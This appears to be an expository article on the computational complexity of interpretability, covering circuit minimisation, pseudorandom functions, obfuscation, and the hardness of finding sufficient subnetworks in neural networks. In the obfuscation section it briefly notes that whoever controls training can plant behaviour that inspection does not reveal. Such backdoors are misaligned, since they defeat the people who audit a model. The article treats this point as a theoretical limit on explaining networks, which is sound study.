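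Proving that MCSP is NP-hard is difficult because a reduction from satisfiability has to turn each unsatisfiable formula into a function that certainly needs many gates, and complexity theorists cannot find explicit functions with that property. *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* makes this precise by showing that NP-hardness of MCSP would separate two complexity classes, EXP and ZPP, that nobody knows how to separate. The best lower bound for explicit functions, which Xu reports as about 3.1n gates, may soon improve, though the new bound would still be tiny for the purposes of MCSP. Two researchers noticed an argument, in a November 2026 OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, that detecting duplicates in a list takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Independent specialists have not yet verified the argument, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI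 model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

Most theorists nevertheless expect the problem to be NP-hard. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proved this for circuits that can all query the same random function. In 2025 Hirahara and Ilango proved that estimating circuit size to within some constant factor is NP-hard, using a reduction slightly slower than polynomial time and three strong assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory. Nearly all known NP-hardness proofs provide a way to convert a solution of the new problem back into a solution of the old one. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, show that no such proof can work for approximate MCSP if program obfuscation is possible and NP has no fast randomised algorithms.

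The complexity of minimisation is easier to determine for restricted representations than for general circuits. Minimising a DNF formula from its truth table has been known to be NP-hard since 1979. *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard* (Glinskih and Riazanov, 2024) lists this and similar results, including Ilango's 2021 theorem on formula size, which assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

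### Tables with blanks, and programs instead of circuits

An explanation that has to be faithful only on a distribution corresponds to a truth table with blanks for inputs whose outputs do not matter. Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding the minimum circuit size for such a table is NP-hard under randomised reductions, even to within a factor of (log N)^ε for some fixed ε above 0. The problem remains hard if the circuit may make a few errors, because the proof shows that it is hard to distinguish tables where a circuit of a given size is right on every filled row from tables where no circuit within that factor of the size does much better than guessing.

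The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of satisfying a collection of conditions by turning on as few switches as possible. Hirahara attaches a separate random function to each switch, then hides the labels using a cryptographic technique called secret sharing, so that only a program containing the random functions of a satisfying set of switches can recover them. Random functions don't compress, so the length of a program limits how many of them it can contain. A short program can therefore get every label right if a few switches suffice, but not if many are necessary.

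The factor (log N)^ε exceeds any constant once the table is long enough, but it grows very slowly, and the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds a circuit within a factor of log N of the smallest size. The proof also concerns large circuits, whose size is a fixed power of N, so it applies to tables that compress only moderately, whereas interpretability researchers hope for rules that are tiny compared with the data.

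In Hirahara's companion theorem, the size of an explanation is the length of a program. Given the code of a generator of labelled examples, the task is to decide whether some program of length s fits all of them. This is NP-hard even under the promise that, whenever no such program exists, every program up to n^(1/(log log n)^O(1)) times longer does barely better than a coin flip, even with unlimited running time. Each function in the proof simply computes whether the sum of a chosen subset of the input bits is odd. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a subset that fits the examples. For 1,000 input bits, that subset is an accurate and readable explanation at most 1,000 bits long, but it is hard to determine whether the subset has a pattern that a much shorter program could generate.

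Much larger gaps are possible for monotone circuits, which use AND and OR gates but no negation. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* shows that, under the randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, learning a monotone formula of size n from examples takes n^Ω(log n) steps, even if the learner can answer with a monotone circuit of size up to n^((log n)^(1−ε)), which is larger than any polynomial. According to its introduction, no earlier result based on standard worst-case assumptions ruled out fast learning of such circuits, even with hypotheses only slightly larger than the target.

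Ordinary methods seem unable to prove that improper learning, which puts no restriction on the learner's answer, is NP-hard. Hirahara cites a theorem of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showing that a proof using standard reductions would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists believe. The evidence that improper learning is hard therefore comes mostly from cryptography.

### Why nobody can learn a pseudorandom function

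A pseudorandom function F has a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute F quickly, but without it no fast algorithm can tell F from a random function, whose outputs are independent coin flips, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs. Suppose a fast learner could query F and return a predictor, in any form, that is right on 51% of inputs. To test whether an unknown function is F or random, we could run the learner on it, pick 40,000 inputs the learner never queried, and count how often the predictor is right. The expected count is about 20,400 for F. For a random function it is 20,000, because the outputs at new inputs are independent of the outputs the learner was given. The standard deviation is 100, so the count would distinguish the two cases almost every time, which contradicts the definition of F.

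Yet F has a short explanation: its program and key, which together take perhaps a few thousand gates. No feasible amount of querying is enough to find this explanation, or even to predict F's next output slightly better than chance.

The only assumption here is that one-way functions exist, since two classic constructions turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function. This assumption also explains the MCSP row of the table. A pseudorandom function's truth table has a small circuit and a random table almost never does, so a fast algorithm for MCSP could distinguish them. The same assumption rules out fast approximate minimisation of arbitrary circuits because, by the Occam argument, a minimiser that met even the generous size limit s^a · m^b when given a lookup table of examples of F would produce a predictor of F.

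Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in 1997 that shallow circuits can compute functions of this kind, which makes the functions more relevant to neural networks. Their function uses a prime p, a number g and a key made up of secret numbers a₀, a₁, ..., a_n. Given an n-bit input, it multiplies a₀ by every a_i for which the i-th input bit is 1, then outputs g raised to that product, modulo p.

With p = 23, g = 2 and the key 3, 5, 7, 4, the input 100 gives the exponent 3 × 5 = 15, and the output is 16, the remainder when 2^15 is divided by 23. The input 101 gives the exponent 60 and the output 9, and the input 111 gives the exponent 420 and the output 4. These numbers are far too small to be secure. With primes hundreds of digits long, predicting such outputs is hard under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees g, g^a and g^b cannot tell g^(ab) from a random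 power of g.

The calculation consists of two long multiplications. The first multiplies the selected secret numbers. The second computes the power of g by multiplying whichever of the precomputed values g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on the exponent's binary digits select. Threshold circuits can multiply many numbers in constant depth. They take remainders modulo many small primes, then use a small table of logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Adding many numbers amounts to counting, which threshold gates do well because they take weighted votes. Further constant-depth steps reassemble the product from its remainders.

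### From threshold circuits to ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 1 if z is at least 1 and 0 if not, so two ReLU units can replace one threshold gate. A ReLU network of constant depth can therefore compute a pseudorandom function on bits. This alone does not rule out learning such networks on the smooth, real-valued inputs that learning theorists usually study.

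Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka ruled this out in 2022, in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. Each coordinate of their inputs follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so the signs of the coordinates are uniformly random bits, and a network can feed those bits to a function that is hard to learn. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1 as a coordinate crosses zero. The construction, which refines one by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, therefore adds units that force the output to 0 whenever a coordinate is too close to zero. A learner for the resulting network would yield a learner for the original function on bits, because one can answer any real-valued query by looking up the original function's value at the signs.

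The network depth at which learning is known to be hard depends on the learner's access. If the learner sees only random examples, two hidden layers are enough to make learning hard, under an assumption about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If the learner can query the network, the theorem covers networks of some larger constant depth and assumes that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. Neither result applies to someone who can read the weights, and neither implies that training ever produces such a network.

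### When lower-bound proofs give learning algorithms

Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova proved a converse to cryptographic hardness for weaker circuit classes in *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016). Most known proofs that small circuits of some class cannot compute some function contain a test on truth tables. The test runs quickly relative to the table's length, accepts a good share of all functions, and rejects every function that small circuits of the class compute. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called proofs that contain such a test natural proofs.

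To learn an unknown function f of the class from queries, one first builds a harder function from f, such that predicting the harder function slightly better than chance is enough to recover f on most inputs. The Nisan–Wigderson generator then assembles many truth tables from the harder function's values. These tables have small circuits because f does, so the test rejects all of them. It accepts many random tables, so it distinguishes the generator's tables from random ones. A standard conversion turns the test into a circuit that predicts f. *Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) describes several learning results based on MCSP that work in this way, by breaking a pseudorandom object built to contain information about the target.

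The theorem was first applied to constant-depth circuits whose gates may also count modulo a fixed prime. Natural proofs against that class have existed since the 1980s, and they yield a learner that uses queries, works under the uniform distribution and takes n^polylog(n) steps. The learner outputs an accurate circuit of comparable size, which may be far larger than the minimum. The method cannot extend to threshold circuits if they can compute pseudorandom functions, because a natural test against threshold circuits would break those functions.

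### What obfuscation hides from someone who reads the code

A person who reads the plain circuit of a pseudorandom function can see its key. Program obfuscation is the attempt to rewrite a working program so that reading it no longer helps. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets define one version, the indistinguishability obfuscator, which turns any circuit into another that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. They report a strong consensus among cryptographers that such obfuscators exist, especially since Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one from well-studied assumptions.

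Suppose two circuits sort a list, one by merging sorted halves and the other by swapping neighbours, and both are padded to the same size. After obfuscation, no fast method can determine which of the two the programmer started with. So complete access to a program's parameters does not, in general, make it feasible to recover the shorter algorithm it was made from. Tracing the obfuscated program still gives a faithful explanation, but the explanation is useless.

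Obfuscation also shows that exact minimisation is hard on working programs with tiny equivalents. Let G be a fast function that stretches a 100-bit seed into 200 bits that look random, and let C_y be the circuit that outputs 1 if G(x) = y and 0 otherwise. For a random y, almost certainly no seed produces y, so C_y always outputs 0, and its obfuscation looks like that of a padded "always 0" circuit. If G did produce y, C_y outputs 1 on at least one seed, but y still looks random, so no fast algorithm can detect the difference. A fast minimiser that reduced every obfuscated "always 0" circuit to zero gates would detect it. This argument does not apply when an explanation only has to be faithful on the uniform distribution, because "always 0" is then an excellent explanation in both cases.

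Goldberg and colleagues prove a stronger conditional result for approximate and improper answers. The searcher again receives the code of a program that generates labelled examples covering every possible input. It is NP-hard to tell whether some circuit of size s fits them all or whether no circuit of size subexponential in s does noticeably better than guessing. The result assumes that a very secure obfuscator exists and that no proof system is optimal, meaning that its proofs of logical truths are never much longer than any other system's.

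In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its code reveals no more than queries to it would. Their example uses two programs that share secret strings a and b. The first outputs b on the input a and 0 on everything else. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone limited to queries will almost never find a, so both programs will seem to output only 0. Someone with the code can run the second program on the first and get a 1, even if both have been obfuscated. So for some functions, access to a network's weights reveals strictly more than queries do, even after obfuscation. Obfuscation also cannot hide a function that is easy to learn from queries.

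All these theorems concern deliberately obfuscated programs. Related methods can let whoever controls a network's training plant behaviour that inspection does not reveal. Ordinary training does not use an obfuscator, and the existence of obfuscation is no evidence that ordinarily trained networks are hard to understand in the same way.

### Which assumptions still stand

Several conjectures about the difficulty of computation were refuted in the autumn of 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of them with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that solving it takes essentially n² steps, but it takes at most n^1.9992. The exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points fell from 3 to 2.9995.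 No row of the table uses either conjecture. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the new technique does not speed up satisfiability.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) later that month does affect the table. ETH was the conjecture that solving satisfiability with n variables and three-variable clauses takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above 0. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in 2^O(n log log n/√log n), as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type save nothing below about 2^6000 variables, so they have no practical benefit.

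Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for a fixed ε. Many bounds based on ETH still hold under it, with a slightly smaller exponent. The monotone learning result appears to be one of these. Its proof converts a satisfiability problem with v variables into a learning problem of size 2^O(√v), so under the randomised form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis a learner would still need about n^((log n)^(1−ε)) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

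Ilango's theorem on formula size is in a worse position. Its proof converts a problem on a k-by-k grid, which takes 2^Ω(k log k) steps under ETH, into a truth table of length 2^O(k). The bound exceeds a polynomial in the table's length only because of the log k factor in the exponent, and Brunner and colleagues point out that the Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot distinguish logarithmic factors. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for a closely related grid problem. The new algorithms are not known to solve that problem faster in general, and Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping its old bound as a separate hypothesis. Minimising formulas from a truth table may well be as hard as previously thought, but the evidence for this is now weaker.

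The NP-hardness results assume only P ≠ NP or its randomised counterpart, both of which remain open. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

Cryptographic assumptions are harder to assess. Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, said in AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA* that the refutation of ETH does not threaten computer security, although later work might force stronger encryption. Then, on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum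 standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

It is therefore unclear whether the Diffie–Hellman assumption behind Naor and Reingold's function is still safe. A similar doubt applies to Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscator, because one of its assumptions concerns elliptic curves, which much of today's internet encryption also uses. The case for pseudorandom functions in threshold circuits does not depend on either assumption, because Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen built such functions from lattice problems in 2012. Most of the post-quantum standards rest on closely related problems. Chen and colleagues' two-hidden-layer result also uses a lattice assumption.

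The refuted conjectures all specified almost exactly how fast a running time must grow, so a tiny improvement was enough to disprove them. Cryptographic hardness of learning requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so it can still hold if much faster algorithms are found. Even if no one-way functions existed, short explanations would not necessarily be easy to find. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to approximate the length of the shortest program that predicts noisy data well, within a factor that depends on how complex the data source is.

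## The complexity of finding circuits inside a network

The theorems so far allow any small circuit as an explanation, but interpretability researchers usually look for a part of the network itself. Adolfi and colleagues formally defined the common versions of this search and classified the computational complexity of most of them. Their theorems concern multilayer perceptrons, whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the ReLU function. The output neuron gives only 0 or 1. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches among a transformer's neurons.

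### What researchers ask for

A subnetwork here is a set of neurons, always including the input and output neurons, together with the connections among them. It is sufficient if deleting the rest of the network leaves the output unchanged. Local sufficiency requires this on a finite list of known inputs, often just one, and global sufficiency requires it on every possible input.

In the toy network (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), the OR gate and either AND gate are sufficient on the input 111. Only the whole network is sufficient on all eight inputs. The equivalent two-gate circuit x1 AND (x2 OR x3) doesn't count because it is not part of the network.

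A minimum sufficient subnetwork is the smallest sufficient subnetwork in the network. A minimal one has no smaller part that is sufficient, but a different sufficient subnetwork may be much smaller. Quasi-minimality is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the searcher know at least one neuron in the sufficient subnetwork, called the breaking point, whose removal changes the output.

Other queries are about which neurons a behaviour depends on. An ablation set is a set of neurons whose deletion changes the network's output. A clamping set is one where fixing the neurons at some chosen value changes the output. A necessary set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient subnetwork. (Input and output neurons are excluded because any one of them would qualify by itself.) After deleting a necessary set, no further deletions can restore the output, but they may be able to after deleting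 an ablation set. In patching, the tester runs the network on one input but gives some neurons the values they have on another input. The goal is to find a small set of neurons for which this is enough to produce the other input's output.

The table gives the complexity of each query. "Second level" refers to the polynomial hierarchy. A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped, and #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to NP problems.

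| Query | On given inputs | On all inputs | With small parameters | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subnetwork of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Complete for the second level | Intractable | Inapproximable |
| Minimal sufficient subnetwork of at most k neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard | Intractable | Open |
| Minimal sufficient subnetwork of any size | Open | Open | Open | Does not apply |
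| Quasi-minimal sufficient subnetwork | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed locally | Does not apply |
| Number of sufficient subnetworks | #P-complete | #P-hard | Intractable | Does not apply |
| Necessary set | NP-hard | NP-hard | Intractable | Inapproximable |
| Ablation or clamping set | NP-complete | NP-hard | Intractable | Inapproximable |
| Patching set | NP-complete | NP-hard | Intractable | Inapproximable |
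| Quasi-minimal patching set | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed locally | Does not apply |
| Does the output survive every deletion of up to k neurons from a region? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Tractable if the region is small (on all inputs, the number of input neurons must be small too) | Open |
| Neurons active on every input in one list and on none in another | Polynomial time | Open | Not needed locally | Does not apply |

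"Intractable" in the fourth column means that the search is not fixed-parameter tractable in certain parameters, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. For sufficient subnetworks, these parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the subnetwork sought. So if the two classes differ, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a sufficient subnetwork of k neurons in a network of N neurons within 2^k · N steps.

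### Hiding a clique in a network

A clique in a graph is a set of points with an edge between every pair. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k points is a standard NP-hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues encode this problem in a four-layer network.

The network has a single input neuron, which passes its value to one neuron for each point of the graph. The next layer has one neuron for each edge. An edge's neuron adds the values of its two endpoints and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both endpoints are active and 0 otherwise. The output neuron counts the active edge neurons and gives 1 if there are at least k(k − 1)/2 of them, which is the number of edges in a clique of k points. On the input 1, every neuron is active and the network outputs 1. (If the graph has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges, it obviously has no such clique and there is nothing to compute.)

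A sufficient subnetwork on the input 1 with at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons must keep the input and output neurons. It also needs at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, or the output would drop to 0, and it needs both endpoints of each of those edges. That leaves room for at most k points. These can have k(k − 1)/2 edges among them only if there are k points and every pair is joined, so such a subnetwork exists exactly when the graph has a clique of k points.

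For a graph with five points A to E, edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE, and k = 3, the network has 12 neurons. The triangle ABC gives a sufficient subnetwork of 8 neurons: three points, three edges, the input and the output. Any other three edges touch at least four points, so they need at least 9 neurons.

The same network can also be used to prove that the global version is NP-hard, because the only other input is 0, and the network and all its subnetworks output 0 on it. The fixed-parameter result follows too, because the depth is always four, all the weights are 0 or 1, and the size of the subnetwork depends only on k. For example, finding a clique of 10 points in a graph of any size amounts to finding a subnetwork of 57 neurons.

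This network's output always equals its input, so a newly written circuit could explain it with a single wire and no gates. As with the three-term formulas, the difficulty comes entirely from the required form of the explanation, which here must be part of the network.

Global sufficiency belongs to the second level of the hierarchy because checking a subnetwork can require checking every input. The proof starts from the problem of taking an OR of three-variable terms that is true for every assignment of its variables and finding the fewest terms that keep it always true. Each term becomes a pair of neurons. An extra neuron, on which every term depends, forces any sufficient subnetwork to keep all the neurons that read the variables, so the only choice left is which terms to keep. This network always outputs 1, so it too has a trivial explanation that is not one of its subnetworks.

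### How far the approximation results go

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit with at most d more neurons than the smallest one, for any fixed d. The proof for sufficient subnetworks joins d + 1 copies of the hard part into one larger network. An answer with at most d surplus neurons must then be minimal on at least one copy.

Fast algorithms also cannot guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the minimum size. For sufficient subnetworks, the proof rules out only approximation ratios close to 1. It does not rule out a fast method that always finds a sufficient subnetwork at most twice the minimum size, which many interpretability researchers would find useful. The results for necessary sets and patching sets are stronger and rule out every constant ratio.

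Three further results concern algorithms that use randomness or make occasional mistakes. Under standard conjectures, they rule out any algorithm that is wrong on only a small absolute number of networks of each size. There are exponentially many networks of a given size, so a method that failed on 1% of them would make too many mistakes for these results to rule it out.

### Why a quasi-minimal subnetwork takes little computation

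To find a quasi-minimal subnetwork, one lists the neurons in any order and considers deleting the first one, the first two, and so on. The network gives the right output with no deletions and fails with everything deleted, so at some point deleting one more neuron must break a working subnetwork. Binary search finds such a point by testing the halfway point and keeping whichever half still starts with a success and ends with a failure. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs of the network.

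The search does not require damage to grow steadily as neurons are deleted, and in neural networks it often doesn't. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the output neuron's total and another subtracts 1. Deleting either one may change the output, while deleting both changes nothing. In that case, a method that deletes one neuron at a time, and stops when every single deletion does damage, will keep both. Simple pruning therefore does not guarantee a minimal subnetwork, and Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a minimal one of unrestricted size as open.

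The shortcut may return a circuit much larger than necessary. In the five-point example, suppose the list begins with the neurons for AB, BC and CA. After the first two deletions, three edge neurons remain and the output is still 1. Deleting CA breaks the circuit, so the search returns 10 neurons with CA as the breaking point, although 8 would be enough. The 10 include the neuron for B, which no longer feeds any active edge. If the list had begun with a neuron that the network cannot do without, the search could have returned the whole network, which is quasi-minimal by definition whenever it has one such neuron.

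A quasi-minimal subnetwork identifies one neuron that matters within it, but does not show which of the others matter. That can be enough for someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. The subnetwork is a short explanation only if the neurons happen to be deleted in a good order. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to choose the order, which may give smaller subnetworks but adds no guarantee about their size.

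### Explanations that select input features

Older research identifies which parts of the input led to a decision, without examining the network's internal computation. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. The toy network outputs 1 on the input 110, and x1 and x2 form a sufficient reason because changing x3 does not change the output.

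Adolfi and colleagues use a version of the clique network to show that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. They remove the input neuron and let the input set each point's value directly, which leaves only one hidden layer. On the input where every point is 1, a set of k features then guarantees the output 1 exactly when its points form a clique.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used such questions to compare types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question, they call one type more interpretable than another if answering the question for that type belongs to a lower complexity class. Their perceptron has no hidden layers and compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Their decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches merge, though no path may test the same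 feature twice.

| Question about one input | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
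| With these features fixed, how many inputs give the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find a smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision, it is enough to rank the features by how much each supports the decision and take them from the top until they guarantee the output. If the output is 1 whenever 5x1 + 3x2 + x3 is at least 4, then on the input 111, x1 = 1 guarantees the output by itself. Counting the inputs that produce a given output is harder because it resembles counting the ways to pack a knapsack, although a fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons.

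The table supports the common belief that multilayer perceptrons are harder to interpret than decision diagrams and perceptrons. It does not settle which of those two is easier, since each is easier for one question. It also shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which some people consider transparent because they can be read from top to bottom.

Barceló and colleagues also show that the question about changing features is easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27 layers, so it is easier for 6 layers than for 36. This result assumes that a certain hierarchy of parameterised complexity classes does not collapse, and it covers networks whose weights have few digits. The one-hidden-layer result for sufficient reasons shows that the gap does not usefully extend to all questions.

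### Averages over a data set

A sufficient reason concerns one decision, while a global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output on every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz proved in 2024 that exactly one such set is minimal (recounted in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). This minimal set contains every feature that can change the output, which may be all the features.

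The 2026 paper relaxes this by requiring the features to determine the output only with some probability. For a single input, this makes the problem harder, because fixing another feature can make the output being explained less likely. With all eight inputs to the toy network equally likely, a random input gives the output 1 with probability 3/8. Fixing x3 at 0 to explain the decision on 110 lowers that probability to 1/4. On average over all inputs, though, fixing another feature never lowers the probability that a random input has the same output as the one being explained. In the toy network, fixing x3 raises this average from about 0.53 to about 0.56.

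That property, monotonicity, makes a simple algorithm work. The algorithm starts with all the features and deletes one at a time as long as the average stays above the required level. When it can't delete any single feature, it can't delete any larger group either, so the remaining set is minimal. Bassan and colleagues prove that the algorithm takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the average is over a fixed data set. Finding a minimal local explanation remains NP-hard for neural networks under the same conditions.

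The algorithm's result may reflect the data set more than the network. Thirty random binary features are almost certain to distinguish every row in a data set of 1,000 rows. Their values identify the row and therefore the output, whatever the network computes.

Bassan and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates a smallest global explanation. When the explanation is a set of features whose change alters the output, the ratio of its size to the minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows in the data set. For the local version, no fast algorithm guarantees any bounded ratio unless P = NP. The global guarantee assumes that the features are statistically independent. Taken literally, this requires every combination of their values to occur in the data set, so twenty binary features that all vary would need about a million rows.

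Restricting attention to realistic inputs can also make explanation harder. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. An ordinary sufficient reason must hold whatever values the remaining pixels take, even if the image no longer looks like a digit. A detector for realistic images can exclude such cases, but it may have to be a neural network, because recognising realistic images is often harder than telling two digits apart. Confirming an explanation then requires showing that no input consistent with it is both accepted by the detector and labelled differently by the tree. Finding a minimal sufficient reason for the tree takes polynomial time without the detector and is NP-hard with it. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that the complexity of explaining the detector dominates that of the combined problem.

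The difficulty of evaluating an explanation therefore depends heavily on how the input distribution is specified. Evaluating an explanation on a list of realistic inputs takes one pass through the list. If the distribution is defined only by a network that recognises its members, even finding one member may be infeasible.

### Which of these results apply to mechanisms

The result about detectors applies directly to circuits. Suppose a subnetwork always outputs 1 and the full network always outputs 0. Since they disagree on every input, they can agree on all the inputs a detector accepts only if it accepts none. Deciding whether it accepts any input is as hard as satisfiability. Testing the subnetwork on samples avoids this problem, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a complete one.

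The fast algorithm for global explanations does not work for finding circuits. It works for explanations because knowing more features never makes the output less predictable on average. Adding neurons to a subnetwork, however, changes the calculation, and adding only one of the pair of neurons that cancel can make the output wrong on every input. The term "global" is also misleading here, because Bassan and colleagues use it for an explanation that covers a fixed data set, while Adolfi and colleagues call that "local" and reserve "global" for all possible inputs. Finding a smallest sufficient subnetwork is already NP-hard for a data set with one row.

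Barceló and colleagues' ranking of models has little bearing on mechanisms, since a perceptron has no internal steps to explain. Checking that a subnetwork is sufficient can also be easier than checking that a set of features is. For a given input, the subnetwork only has to be run once, but checking the features may require trying every combination of values for the other features.

### What follows for trained networks

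Adolfi and colleagues use their theorems to explain the mixed record of automated methods for finding subnetworks. One example is a 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, which tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on behaviour. They argue that because the algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks. That would explain why such methods often return something useful that contains superfluous parts and fails on new inputs. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems do not establish it. The hardness result for minimal subnetworks applies when their size is limited, and the algorithm sets no limit. Removing components one at a time would also fail when neurons cancel each other's effects, even if some other fast method could find a minimal subnetwork.

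They also connect the gap between local and global sufficiency to "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model matches a network on test data but not elsewhere. Explaining such failures does not require complexity theory. In the toy case, x1 AND x2 fails on 101 because the data never included that input. The theorem shows that finding a small subnetwork without this defect can be much harder than finding one with it.

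The hardness proofs use hand-built networks that encode graphs and formulas and compute functions nobody would train a network to compute, so the results may not carry over to trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They accept that training might produce structure that makes the search easier, but say the available evidence is against it. That evidence comes largely from experiments in which heuristics gave inconsistent or unfaithful results. It shows that those heuristics are unreliable on the networks tested, but a better algorithm could still exist for the same networks. Barceló and colleagues are more cautious about their own theorems and list the worst-case focus as a limitation.

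Redundancy might make circuits easier to find, because a heuristic search is more likely to succeed when many subnetworks can produce the same behaviour. But each of those subnetworks is then a competing explanation, and finding one does not show how many others exist. For a suspected group of 20 neurons, a researcher can at least test every combination of deletions on a given input, which takes about a million runs.

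Complete access to a network, a common reason for optimism, does not guarantee that finding its circuits is feasible. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), which contains the first versions of the results on sufficient subnetworks, addresses the hope among cognitive scientists that artificial networks will be easier to explain than brains. The hope rests on researchers' ability to record and alter every neuron in an artificial network. In the clique network, every weight is visible and every experiment is possible, yet finding the smallest sufficient subnetwork is still NP-hard.

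Adolfi and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on interpreting networks. The local searches for sufficient, ablation, clamping and patching sets are in NP, so one can translate them into satisfiability problems and try SAT solvers, which succeed on many large instances that arise in practice. The search for globally sufficient sets cannot be translated this way unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Other options are to look for parameters that stay small in real networks, or to accept sets that are not the smallest possible but still come with a useful guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues discovery algorithms with provable guarantees. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest allowing the subnetwork's output to differ somewhat from the network's. Most of the searches in their table require an exact match on a single bit, and it is still unknown how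 much a tolerance would help.

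## Cases where extraction is provably cheap

The hardness proofs rely on families of circuits or networks that can contain lookup tables, graph encodings or ciphers. Other theorems show that extraction takes polynomial time when the family is restricted. Large trained networks may or may not satisfy these restrictions.

### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the next letter determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Its size is its number of states. For example, an automaton with two states ("even so far" and "odd so far") can accept exactly the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's.

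| Given | Asked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An automaton with n states | The smallest exactly equivalent automaton | About n log n steps |
| An automaton | The smallest automaton that is wrong on only finitely many strings | Polynomial time |
| An automaton | One with at most s states that is wrong on at most m strings | NP-complete |
| A probabilistic automaton | The smallest exactly equivalent one | NP-hard |
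| A list of labelled strings | The smallest automaton that fits the list | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Membership and equivalence queries | The smallest exactly equivalent automaton | Polynomial time |

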